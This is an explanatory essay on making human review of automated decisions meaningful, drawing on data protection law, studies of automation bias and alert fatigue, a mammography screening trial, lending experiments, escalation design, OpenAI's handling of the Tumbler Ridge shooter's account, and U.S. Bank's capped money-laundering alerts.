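Data protection law's rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision is solely automated, so the law needs a test of genuine human review. Without one, a company could avoid the rules by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, set out a test in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). Under this test, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

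This covers authority, skill and evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or mention penalties for reviewers. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), went further. Data Protection Report (2019) summarised the ICO's position that reviewers must feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law might treat those decisions as solely automated. Mondaq reported a related warning that if the output is too hard to interpret, the review isn't meaningful, however much effort the reviewer makes.

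The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now makes meaningful human involvement the statutory test. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March, is draft guidance on these provisions. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in summer 2026, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect before 2027.

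The draft also addresses when a person must be involved. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises organisations to identify the decision first, because otherwise they may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one of its examples, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting is an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it. A doctor's examination three hours later presumably does not change this, since the patient has already waited.

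For the same reason, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, a review that a person can request afterwards. An automated decision is still automated even if the person can appeal it.

A UK organisation that fails the test may still be acting lawfully, but it must provide the safeguards for automated decisions: information about the decision, and ways to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data. In its work on recruitment, the ICO says employers can choose between consistent human involvement and automation with safeguards. If a company can't review its decisions properly, the second option is at least honest. Otherwise, applicants may believe that a person has considered their case and never learn that they could ask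 for human intervention.

These tests rely on judgment, and a manager can't use them to determine whether 86 seconds is enough. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Rare errors and persuasive software

Reviewers can have everything on the list and still miss errors when errors are rare, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

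Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later found, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, that most of the effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. Wolfe's group then found that people still missed rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers. An undo button is therefore worth having but may not be enough. The percentages come from volunteers looking at artificial pictures, so reviewers of loan files may do better or worse.

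If the same pattern holds for other kinds of review, the choice of cases affects how well reviewers check them. Suppose the miss rates from the luggage experiment applied to the invented organisation, and 1% of all its decisions were wrong. Reviewers would miss 30% of the errors in a random selection of cases, but only 16% if a deferral rule gave them cases of which 10% were wrong. Sending reviewers extra cases just to be safe can therefore make them worse at checking the risky ones. Improving the system has a similar effect, because reviewers become less alert as errors become rarer. Naito argues that much of the apparent reduction in review effort from more accurate models comes from reviewers checking less. People who approve AI agents' actions all day face the same difficulty.

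The system's answer can also mislead the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment, or the evidence, should have led to a different conclusion. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout. The researchers inserted errors into the other group's advice on three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second.

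The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been trained in its weaknesses, but its errors still lowered their scores. The gap of about 12 points combines automation bias with any benefit the first group got from correct advice on the three disputed cases. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing useful help. The trial was also small and used written cases instead of patients.

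Naito notes that explaining the system's reasoning to reviewers has often failed to reduce automation bias. An organisation can instead ask reviewers to record their own verdict on some cases before they see the system's. This takes longer, because reviewers must work through the evidence without a suggested answer, but it gives the organisation independent judgments to compare with the system's decisions.

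### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors who prescribe medicines on a computer, by contrast, often reject nearly all of the software's alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which doctors overrode about 90% to 96% of alerts about possible prescribing errors. More than half of the overrides happened because the alert was clinically irrelevant. Dismissing an irrelevant alert is the right decision, so a 95% override rate could reflect either careful review or alert fatigue, in which people have seen so many useless warnings that they stop reading them and dismiss the important ones too.

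The rate varies with the alerts and the people who receive them. At the Taiwanese teaching hospital that Poly and colleagues studied, alerts appeared on only about 3% of prescriptions, and neurologists accepted 53% of theirs. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a doctor would accept an alert, so that the hospital could hide those the doctor would probably reject. The model predicted well over 80% of responses correctly. But it was trained on doctors' actual responses, which aren't always right. If tired doctors had been dismissing a useful warning, the model would predict that they would reject it, and the hospital would hide it.

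In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) tried a similar method on live alerts in a New York hospital system. The number of different alerts that could interrupt a clinician there had grown from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. One alert reminded clinicians to offer a shingles vaccine, and in December 2018 clinicians ordered the vaccine after only 6.4% of these reminders. The researchers used a model to hide the reminders that a clinician was least likely to act on. For six weeks, they turned the model on and off in alternate weeks.

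The model hid 44% of the reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hidden reminders had apparently been taking up attention for almost no benefit. However, three weeks with the model on and three with it off are too few to rule out a small drop in orders, and missing a vaccine reminder matters less than missing a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. A hospital that wanted to hide drug warnings would need to check patient outcomes as well as the number of orders.

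Sepsis alerts show how an inaccurate model can use up reviewers' time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

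Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. They would also have found many of those cases without the model, which flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all patients with sepsis. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about seven in eight flagged patients, but might have missed sepsis in the others.

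Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan figures describe the older version, so a hospital with the newer one needs to test it on its own wards. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still lists alarm fatigue and performance in new hospitals among the main obstacles to using such models.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

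A manager whose reviewers approve 98% of the system's decisions may reply that the system is good and most of its decisions are right. This may well be true. If p is again the system's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers correct and f the share of correct decisions that they overturn, the override rate is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose reviewers override 2% of cases and never overturn a correct decision. The system could be wrong 2% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers catching one error in ten. Out of 10,000 cases, reviewers would override 200 decisions in either scenario, but in the second they would miss 1,800 errors.

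Other records don't resolve the ambiguity. A log that shows 1.2 seconds per case can rule out a proper review, but a reviewer who logs 6 minutes may have spent part of that time on a phone call or a coffee break. Complaints miss the mistakes that people don't contest, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Later events sometimes reveal a mistake, as when a borrower defaults, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

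To tell whether the system is good or the reviewers are inattentive, the organisation needs a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewers' own verdicts. It can get one by planting errors or by having someone else review the same cases blind.

A planted error is a case that the organisation knows was decided wrongly and puts in the queue to look like any other. Airports have done this for years with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of d. If they catch 80 out of 100, d is probably between about 71% and 87%. Planting correct decisions that look suspicious gives a rough estimate of f, but it will overstate f if most real cases are more straightforward.

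Once the organisation has d and f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the system is wrong:

p = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose reviewers override 3% of all decisions, including 50% of the wrong ones (d) and 1% of the correct ones (f). The system is then wrong in about 4.1% of cases, and reviewers miss half of those errors. A manager who sees only the override rate would know neither the system's error rate nor the share of errors that reviewers miss.

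Planted errors have to be realistic, and the organisation must withdraw them before they affect anyone. They show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. They can also make reviewers look better than they are, because planting makes errors more common and people search harder when they expect to find something. An organisation that plants errors for one week a year will measure an unusually alert team. Planting a few every day keeps reviewers more alert and measures how they perform under normal conditions. Staff should know about the practice, but not which cases are planted. Managers should be slow to punish individual misses, or reviewers may start overturning correct decisions to protect themselves.

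In a blind re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases that the first reviewer approved. The second reviewer sees the evidence but neither the system's decision nor the first verdict, and has the full time for each case. This can uncover mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it takes more reviewer time per error than a test with planted errors, because real errors are rare. If 2% of approvals are wrong, 200 re-reviews at 12 minutes each take 40 hours and turn up about four errors, whereas reviewers can check 100 planted errors in 20 hours. The second reviewer can also be wrong or share the first one's misconceptions, so someone with more expertise should settle their disagreements.

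### Measuring the 40 reviewers

The organisation has assumed that a proper review takes 6 minutes. Suppose it tests this by planting errors while its reviewers work at four different speeds. For simplicity, suppose also that 10% of the deferred decisions are wrong and that all types of case are equally risky.

| Time per case | Cases reviewed a day | Share of errors caught | Errors caught a day |
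|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 10,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 6 minutes | 2,400 | 30% | 72 |
| 12 minutes | 1,200 | 80% | 96 |
| 20 minutes | 720 | 90% | 65 |

Twelve minutes is the best of the four review times. Halving it doubles the number of cases reviewed but cuts the share of errors caught by more than half. Twenty-minute reviews are a little better but leave too many cases unopened. This result depends on the invented detection rates. If reviewers caught 60% of errors in 6 minutes, they would find 144 errors a day and should work at that speed.

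The calculation uses only the total number of errors and gives each the same weight. It is less suitable for refusals of medical treatment, where each patient needs a review good enough to catch a mistake in their own case. An insurer might therefore choose 20-minute reviews and issue fewer denials.

An average catch rate can also hide a decline during the day. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each case in a six-hour day might catch 90% of errors in the first four hours and 60% in the last two, for an average of 80%. The organisation can detect this by spreading planted errors evenly over the shift and comparing hourly catch rates. It might then schedule the highest-stakes cases early, stagger the shifts, or give reviewers other work in the afternoon.

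Comparing reviewers is informative if the organisation assigns cases at random. In the data that Chen and colleagues collected, some clinicians responded to none of their vaccine reminders and others to as many as 92%, but those clinicians also had different patients. If one reviewer overrides 0.1% of randomly assigned cases and colleagues override 3%, differences between the cases are unlikely to be the reason. Planted errors can show whether that reviewer is approving everything or the colleagues are overturning too much.

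At 12 minutes a case, the organisation's effective review capacity is 1,200 cases a day, half the earlier figure and 1.2% of all its decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 deferred cases would take 120,000 minutes a day and require 334 reviewers. The present 40 reviewers leave 8,800 cases unreviewed on the first day and a backlog of 44,000 after five days.

The earlier plan was to let 7,600 of the deferred cases run without review and give the other 2,400 to people. Those 2,400 now need 480 hours of review a day, and the team has 240. Going back to 6 minutes per case would let the team review them all, but reviewers would miss 70% of the errors. The organisation has to reduce the number of high-stakes decisions it makes each day, or find another 1,200 cases that can safely go without review.

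## Escalation: getting the case to someone able to decide it

Once a case has been deferred to a person, escalation determines who that person is and what they can do about it. A reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the knowledge or authority to decide a case. A moderator who speaks no Somali can't judge a Somali post, however long they spend on it, and a junior underwriter may see that a refusal is a mistake but have no power to reverse it.

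### Levels of review

*Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes how platforms usually divide the work. Outside companies supply large teams that apply written procedures to thousands of reports. The platform's own employees, who specialise in a region or a type of abuse, investigate tens or hundreds of high-risk cases and deal with the police when necessary.

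The levels differ in access as well as skill. TSPA explains that an outside contractor may be able to rule on a reported message but not see everything needed to investigate the inbox of a possible child abuser. Asking a second contractor with better judgment wouldn't help, because that person couldn't open the inbox either.

Specialists are few, so the first level can easily overload them. Suppose the organisation's 40 reviewers handle 1,200 cases a day at 12 minutes each and escalate 5% of them. If a specialist needs 45 minutes for each of those 60 cases, the work takes 45 hours a day and the organisation needs seven or eight specialists. If reviewers escalate 10%, it needs 15. Reviewers have a reason to escalate more, because passing on a hard case is quicker than deciding it and moves the blame for any mistake to someone else.

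To detect unnecessary escalation, the organisation can ask reviewers to record a provisional verdict on each case they escalate, and hide it from the specialist until the specialist has decided. If the two verdicts agree in 95% of cases, the reviewers could probably have settled most of them themselves. A low escalation rate can be just as bad a sign if daily targets discourage reviewers from escalating cases.

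### What moves a case up

Disagreement between reviewers is the easiest trigger to apply. The video of the speech in Pakistan's parliament reached Meta's specialists this way. If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. Using this trigger requires a second review of every case, and the gain is smaller in practice because people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

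Disagreement between a person and a machine can also escalate a case. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of breast cancer screening, two radiologists and an AI system assessed each examination separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how an AI score above a set value sent the examination to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This trigger works even when reviewers are confident but wrong, and so would not ask for help themselves.

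Severity is a reason to escalate a case even when everyone agrees on the decision. A moderator may be sure that a threat against a named school is a joke, but the consequences of being wrong justify a second opinion from someone who can see the whole account.

A case is novel when no existing rule fits it. Once a specialist has decided it, the organisation can turn the decision into a rule that the first level applies to similar cases. TSPA recommends keeping a new and frequently changing policy with contractors who work inside the company until the policy settles.

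The law sometimes requires a reviewer to escalate a case. It may name the person who must decide, as Arizona's version of one-sided automation does for medical denials, or it may require a report to an outside body.

### Time limits and owners

Each level needs a time limit, and the limits together have to be shorter than the time before the harm occurs. Suppose the organisation sets up three levels for reported threats:

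| Level | Who decides | What they can do | When the case moves up | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generalist reviewer | Remove or restore the post | Reviewers disagree, no rule fits, or the post names a target | 2 hours |
| 2 | Specialist in the language or type of threat | Read the account's history and suspend the account | The history suggests a real plan | 1 hour |
| 3 | Duty manager with legal advice | Refer the case to the police | This level makes the final decision | 30 minutes |

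A case that goes through all three levels may take three and a half hours, which is too long if a user has posted that something will happen tonight. So the most urgent cases have to go straight to the duty manager.

If a level misses its time limit, the case can move up automatically. This stops an urgent case from expiring in the queue, but it is dangerous when the whole first level falls behind, because every waiting case then reaches the specialists at once. Somebody has to be able to suspend the rule and choose which cases go up.

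Each case also needs one named owner who must see that it gets a decision. Without an owner, the first reviewer may consider the case handed over even though the specialist hasn't opened it. Ownership should pass to the next level only when someone there accepts the case. The organisation should also name a deputy for nights and holidays.

### One radiologist or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most women screened don't have cancer and breast radiologists are scarce, so knowing which mammograms need a second reader would save radiologists a great deal of time. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in southwest Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to standard double reading or to a process with AI support.

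*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Any of these radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists jointly decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

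The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
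| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI support. Almost all of the saving came from second readings, because only 3,800 examinations, or 7.2%, scored 10. The number of consensus meetings didn't fall. Doubtful images apparently remained doubtful whether one radiologist or two had looked at them first. An organisation that halves its first-level work should therefore not expect to need fewer people to decide escalated cases.

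Radiologists also found 29% more cancers with AI support. The extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and none were of the low-grade, non-invasive type that raises concerns about unnecessary treatment. Removing second readings would be unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the gain probably came from the marks and the visible scores. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores to make them more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it wasn't. Showing the scores makes use of the tendency to miss rare errors, but it also means the trial tested routing and reading support together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

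The main worry about using one reader is that some cancers will be missed and appear before the next screening. The rate of these interval cancers was the trial's primary outcome. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't prove a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did.

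Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers that were found at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Among women without cancer, both methods correctly cleared 98.5%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

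The radiologists could overrule the software, and they often did. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled, and most of those 400 would presumably have had no cancer.

Two features of the trial limit what other organisations can copy. All 16 readers were breast radiologists, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so a case that stayed at the lowest level still had an expert reader. A platform with newly trained generalists at its first level can't assume that one of them is enough. The routing also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of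 Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the hospital leaves its threshold at 10.

### Mortgages that software refers to underwriters

Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, gives them an automated underwriting system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists four recommendations DU can make. "Approve/Eligible" means the borrower's risk and the loan's terms are both acceptable. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks some other requirement. "Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high for automated approval. "Out of Scope" means DU can't assess this kind of loan, so this recommendation is a novelty trigger.

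According to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019), when DU refers a loan based on accurate information, the lender can't overrule DU and deliver the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan. The lender can correct any mistakes in the data and resubmit, decline the application, or have an underwriter assess it under the separate requirements for manual underwriting. *Module 2*, a training course on DU, adds that the lender must make the final decision to approve or decline whichever method it uses.

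Manual underwriting takes longer and needs more documents, so lenders have an incentive to keep it rare. According to Upstart's own figures, staff handled only 9% of its loans in 2025. Manual review benefits those borrowers only if people judge such cases better than software does.

An experiment at an American car-loan company suggests that human reviewers often aren't better than an algorithm at deciding hard cases. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied about 140,000 loans to borrowers with poor credit. The company had randomly assigned the applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

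These are the loans that a rule based on risk would send to an underwriter. The underwriters' incentives may partly explain the result, since the gap was larger where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment also compared people with software on a random mix of applications, whereas a mortgage underwriter handles cases that software has already flagged. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt that a case should go to a person merely because it is risky.

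### What happens when lenders can change the answer

Some evidence on when human discretion helps comes from suppliers that sell to businesses on credit. For *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with Credit2B, whose model gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Many suppliers' internal controls restricted how far staff could depart from the recommendation.

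The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use their expertise and private information about the customer. The experiment changed how much authority staff had over a decision they were already making. The two groups should on average have had the same skill and information.

*Machine + Man*, the researchers' 2019 draft, reports that suppliers with the slider began to depart further from the model's recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among their customers than among the other group's.

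The improvement was concentrated among private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies and private ones with accounts, discretion made no detectable difference to defaults. Staff seem to have helped where they knew something about a customer that was unavailable to the model. In the draft, discretion also worsened payment performance among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider had a 68% larger increase in orders overall, so they may have accepted more risk in return for sales.

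These results come from trade credit, where a supplier deals with the same customer repeatedly, but a mortgage underwriter rarely has that kind of relationship. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. The draft discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, although the random assignment makes it harder for that connection to affect the comparison.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses added more value to an AI model's recommendations when the decision relied on soft information, such as impressions that don't fit into a form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them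 to question the AI's advice.

A lender could use these findings to choose its escalation triggers. A self-employed applicant with an unusual but well-documented income is a good case for an underwriter, who can read the documents and phone the accountant. An applicant whose debts are plainly too large for a reliably recorded salary may be just as risky, but an underwriter has little to add except the power to make an exception. An underwriter still has to decide that case if the lender reserves its class for people, but for accountability or because a refusal would be severe, rather than to improve prediction.

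### The account OpenAI did not refer to the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and the company had sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. But the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would have met the threshold for referring the account to law enforcement.

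Deferral worked in this case, since the software flagged the account and people reviewed it. The failure, at least in hindsight, was in deciding whether to refer the case to an authority that could investigate the person. A company can ban an account and fairly easily reverse the ban, but only the police have the powers needed to find out whether someone has weapons or has threatened people offline.

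The ban also left OpenAI with less to observe. The shooter opened a second account, which the company's system for catching returning banned users didn't find. According to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named the shooter. When a reviewer closes an account because of possible violence, the case should probably stay open with a named owner who looks for signs that the person has returned.

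ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* reports that OpenAI set a high threshold for referring users to police because it wanted to protect their privacy and avoid the distress that overly broad referrals could cause. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, angry or frightened, and a visit from armed police could seriously harm them.

Reviewers working under time pressure also need to know exactly which threshold applies. The Standard quotes OpenAI as having required a "credible or imminent" plan, while the letter refers to planning that was credible and imminent. A detailed plan for an attack next year would meet only the first version.

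O'Leary wrote that, several months before the letter, OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to help refine the criteria. The company made the criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

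Such a change can help reviewers catch many more people who are planning attacks. Suppose each planner has a 50% chance of mentioning each of the three elements, independently of the others. A rule that requires all three would catch one planner in eight, and a rule that requires at least two would catch half. The looser rule would also flag more people who aren't planning attacks, such as novelists. OpenAI's letter gives no figures for how many accounts the company's reviewers examine or refer, so outsiders can't tell how many more referrals the new criteria produce or how many prove useful.

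Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would set up direct points of contact with the country's police and regularly check the thresholds in its automated detection. A direct contact gets an urgent referral to someone who knows what to do with it, but it doesn't give the police more investigators.

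### Flooding the receiver

A company can hire more specialists for its own second level, but not for an outside body such as the police. When it escalates a case to an outside body, it uses some of that body's effective review capacity, usually without paying for it or knowing how much is left.

Reports of child sexual abuse material illustrate the problem. American law requires online companies that become aware of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports on to police in the United States and abroad. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined, while an unnecessary report has almost no consequences for the company, so staff who are unsure have a strong incentive to report.

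Software makes reports easy to send, because it can recognise copies of known images and prepare the reports automatically. Assessing them is still slow, because someone has to establish who sent the material, where that person lives and whether a child is in danger now. An old picture that a user shared in outrage can arrive through the same channel as a new one from an abuser's home. When the senders of a report leave out details, the police have to find them, which makes the case even slower to assess.

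Sending investigators more cases can reduce the number of genuine ones they investigate. Suppose a police unit can investigate 50 referrals a month. Companies with strict criteria send it 40, of which 20 concern a real danger, and the unit investigates them all. The companies then loosen their criteria and send 400 referrals, of which 40 concern a real danger. If the unit can't tell the referrals apart and picks 50 at random, it will investigate only about 5 of the 40.

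This can happen even if no company is careless. If 20 companies each refer 20 accounts a month, each may think it is referring only a few, but the unit still receives 400.

The outcome is much better if the police can tell which referrals to open first. If the companies marked the most urgent 50 and those included 30 of the 40 dangerous people, the unit would investigate more dangerous people than it did under the strict criteria. Companies can therefore loosen their criteria more safely if reviewers state in each referral why they sent it, how soon harm might occur and what evidence supports it. Combining reports about the same person also saves the police time. None of this works if every sender marks every case as urgent, and they are likely to do so if they learn that the police open nothing else.

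A platform that finds child abuse material must report it even when NCMEC is busy, so it can only help by making each report quicker to assess. A company has more freedom to adjust the threshold for referrals about possible violence, where OpenAI, for example, sets its own criteria. To adjust it sensibly, the company needs to know from the police which referrals led to an investigation and which wasted their time. Privacy rules and active investigations may prevent officers from discussing individual cases, but they could still give each company a monthly count of each kind.

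## Caps: limiting decisions to what reviewers can handle

When reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can cap the number of decisions its system makes or the number of alerts it sends for review. Both caps shorten the review queue, but only a cap on decisions slows the system to a pace that reviewers can match. With a cap on alerts, the system runs at full speed and reviewers don't see the cases they have no time for. A bank that caps its alerts, for example, still carries out the payments that would otherwise have been flagged.

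### How many decisions the reviewers can support

If a share r of the system's decisions needs review and each review takes L minutes, N decisions take N × r × L minutes of reviewer time. This can't exceed the effective review capacity, C, so

maximum number of decisions = C / (r × L)

For the organisation with 40 reviewers, C is 14,400 minutes a day and r is 10%. If a proper review takes 6 minutes, the maximum is 14,400 / (0.10 × 6), or 24,000 decisions a day, but the system makes 100,000.

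| Reviewers | Share needing review (r) | Minutes per review (L) | Maximum decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 6 | 24,000 |
| 40 | 10% | 12 | 12,000 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 12 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 2.4% | 12 | 37,500 |
| 80 | 2.4% | 12 | 100,000 |

The tests with planted errors supported 12-minute reviews, which halve the maximum. Leaving low-stakes cases unreviewed cuts r to 2.4% and more than offsets that reduction, but the organisation still has to halve its decisions or double its staff. If ten reviewers are off sick, the maximum falls by a quarter that day.

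A single cap on all 100,000 decisions would needlessly slow the hiding of spam comments that reviewers never look at. Suppose the 2,400 cases that need review all come from one class, temporary account suspensions. The system issues 8,000 of these a day, so r for the class is 30%. The cap is then 14,400 / (0.30 × 12), or 4,000 suspensions a day, and the other 92,000 decisions can continue as before.

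A cap of 4,000 would leave reviewers without the spare time that keeps a queue short. If the organisation plans to fill 95% of their time, the cap is 3,800. The share needing review, r, can also change. If a new kind of scam raises it to 40%, those 3,800 suspensions produce 1,520 reviews, which take 27% more time than the team has.

The organisation can deal with this by capping reviewer time instead of the number of decisions. Each case sent for review uses some of the day's minutes, and the system stops issuing suspensions when the minutes run out. Naito also recommends a cap on time, such as 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. If the cases are harder than expected, the examiners finish fewer but don't have to hurry. Naito would compare past workloads with error rates and set the limit below the workload at which errors start to rise.

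A manager can also raise the maximum by lowering r, the share of decisions sent to reviewers. This may only require changing the deferral threshold. In theory, halving r raises the maximum as much as doubling the staff. This is an improvement if the cases that no longer reach a reviewer are harmless. If they aren't, the manager is limiting only the number of alerts, and harmful decisions go through without review.

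### U.S. Bank's alert caps

American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect a link to crime. In 2018, the authorities penalised U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, for limiting the number of alerts its staff investigated. The details come from *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an order by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and from a statement of facts that the bank's parent company agreed with the Department of Justice.

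U.S. Bank's monitoring software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. A bank would normally choose a score that indicates a certain level of risk and investigate everything above it. On the software vendor's advice, U.S. Bank instead capped alerts at 1,500 a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. It also ran 22 rules, called queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity, and it capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most.

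The bank usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators should concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it had capped the busiest queries too, which weakens this otherwise sensible reason. The bank acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the limits and that this was a risk. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

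In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Under another rule, an account that had triggered a query alert couldn't trigger a new one for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

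### Testing below the threshold

U.S. Bank knew what it was missing because, from at least 2007, investigators had examined some transactions that fell just short of the cutoff for an alert. This below-threshold testing estimates what the bank would gain by lowering the cutoff slightly. The cutoff is probably low enough if almost none of the sampled cases lead to a report, and it is too high if many do.

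By October 2009, staff had tested 47 such cases and filed suspicious activity reports on 17 of them. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme gave the rate as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator could easily argue for investigating more alerts, and that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". In November 2011, an employee reported that filing rates over the previous year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four queries tested. FinCEN gives the overall average as 50%.

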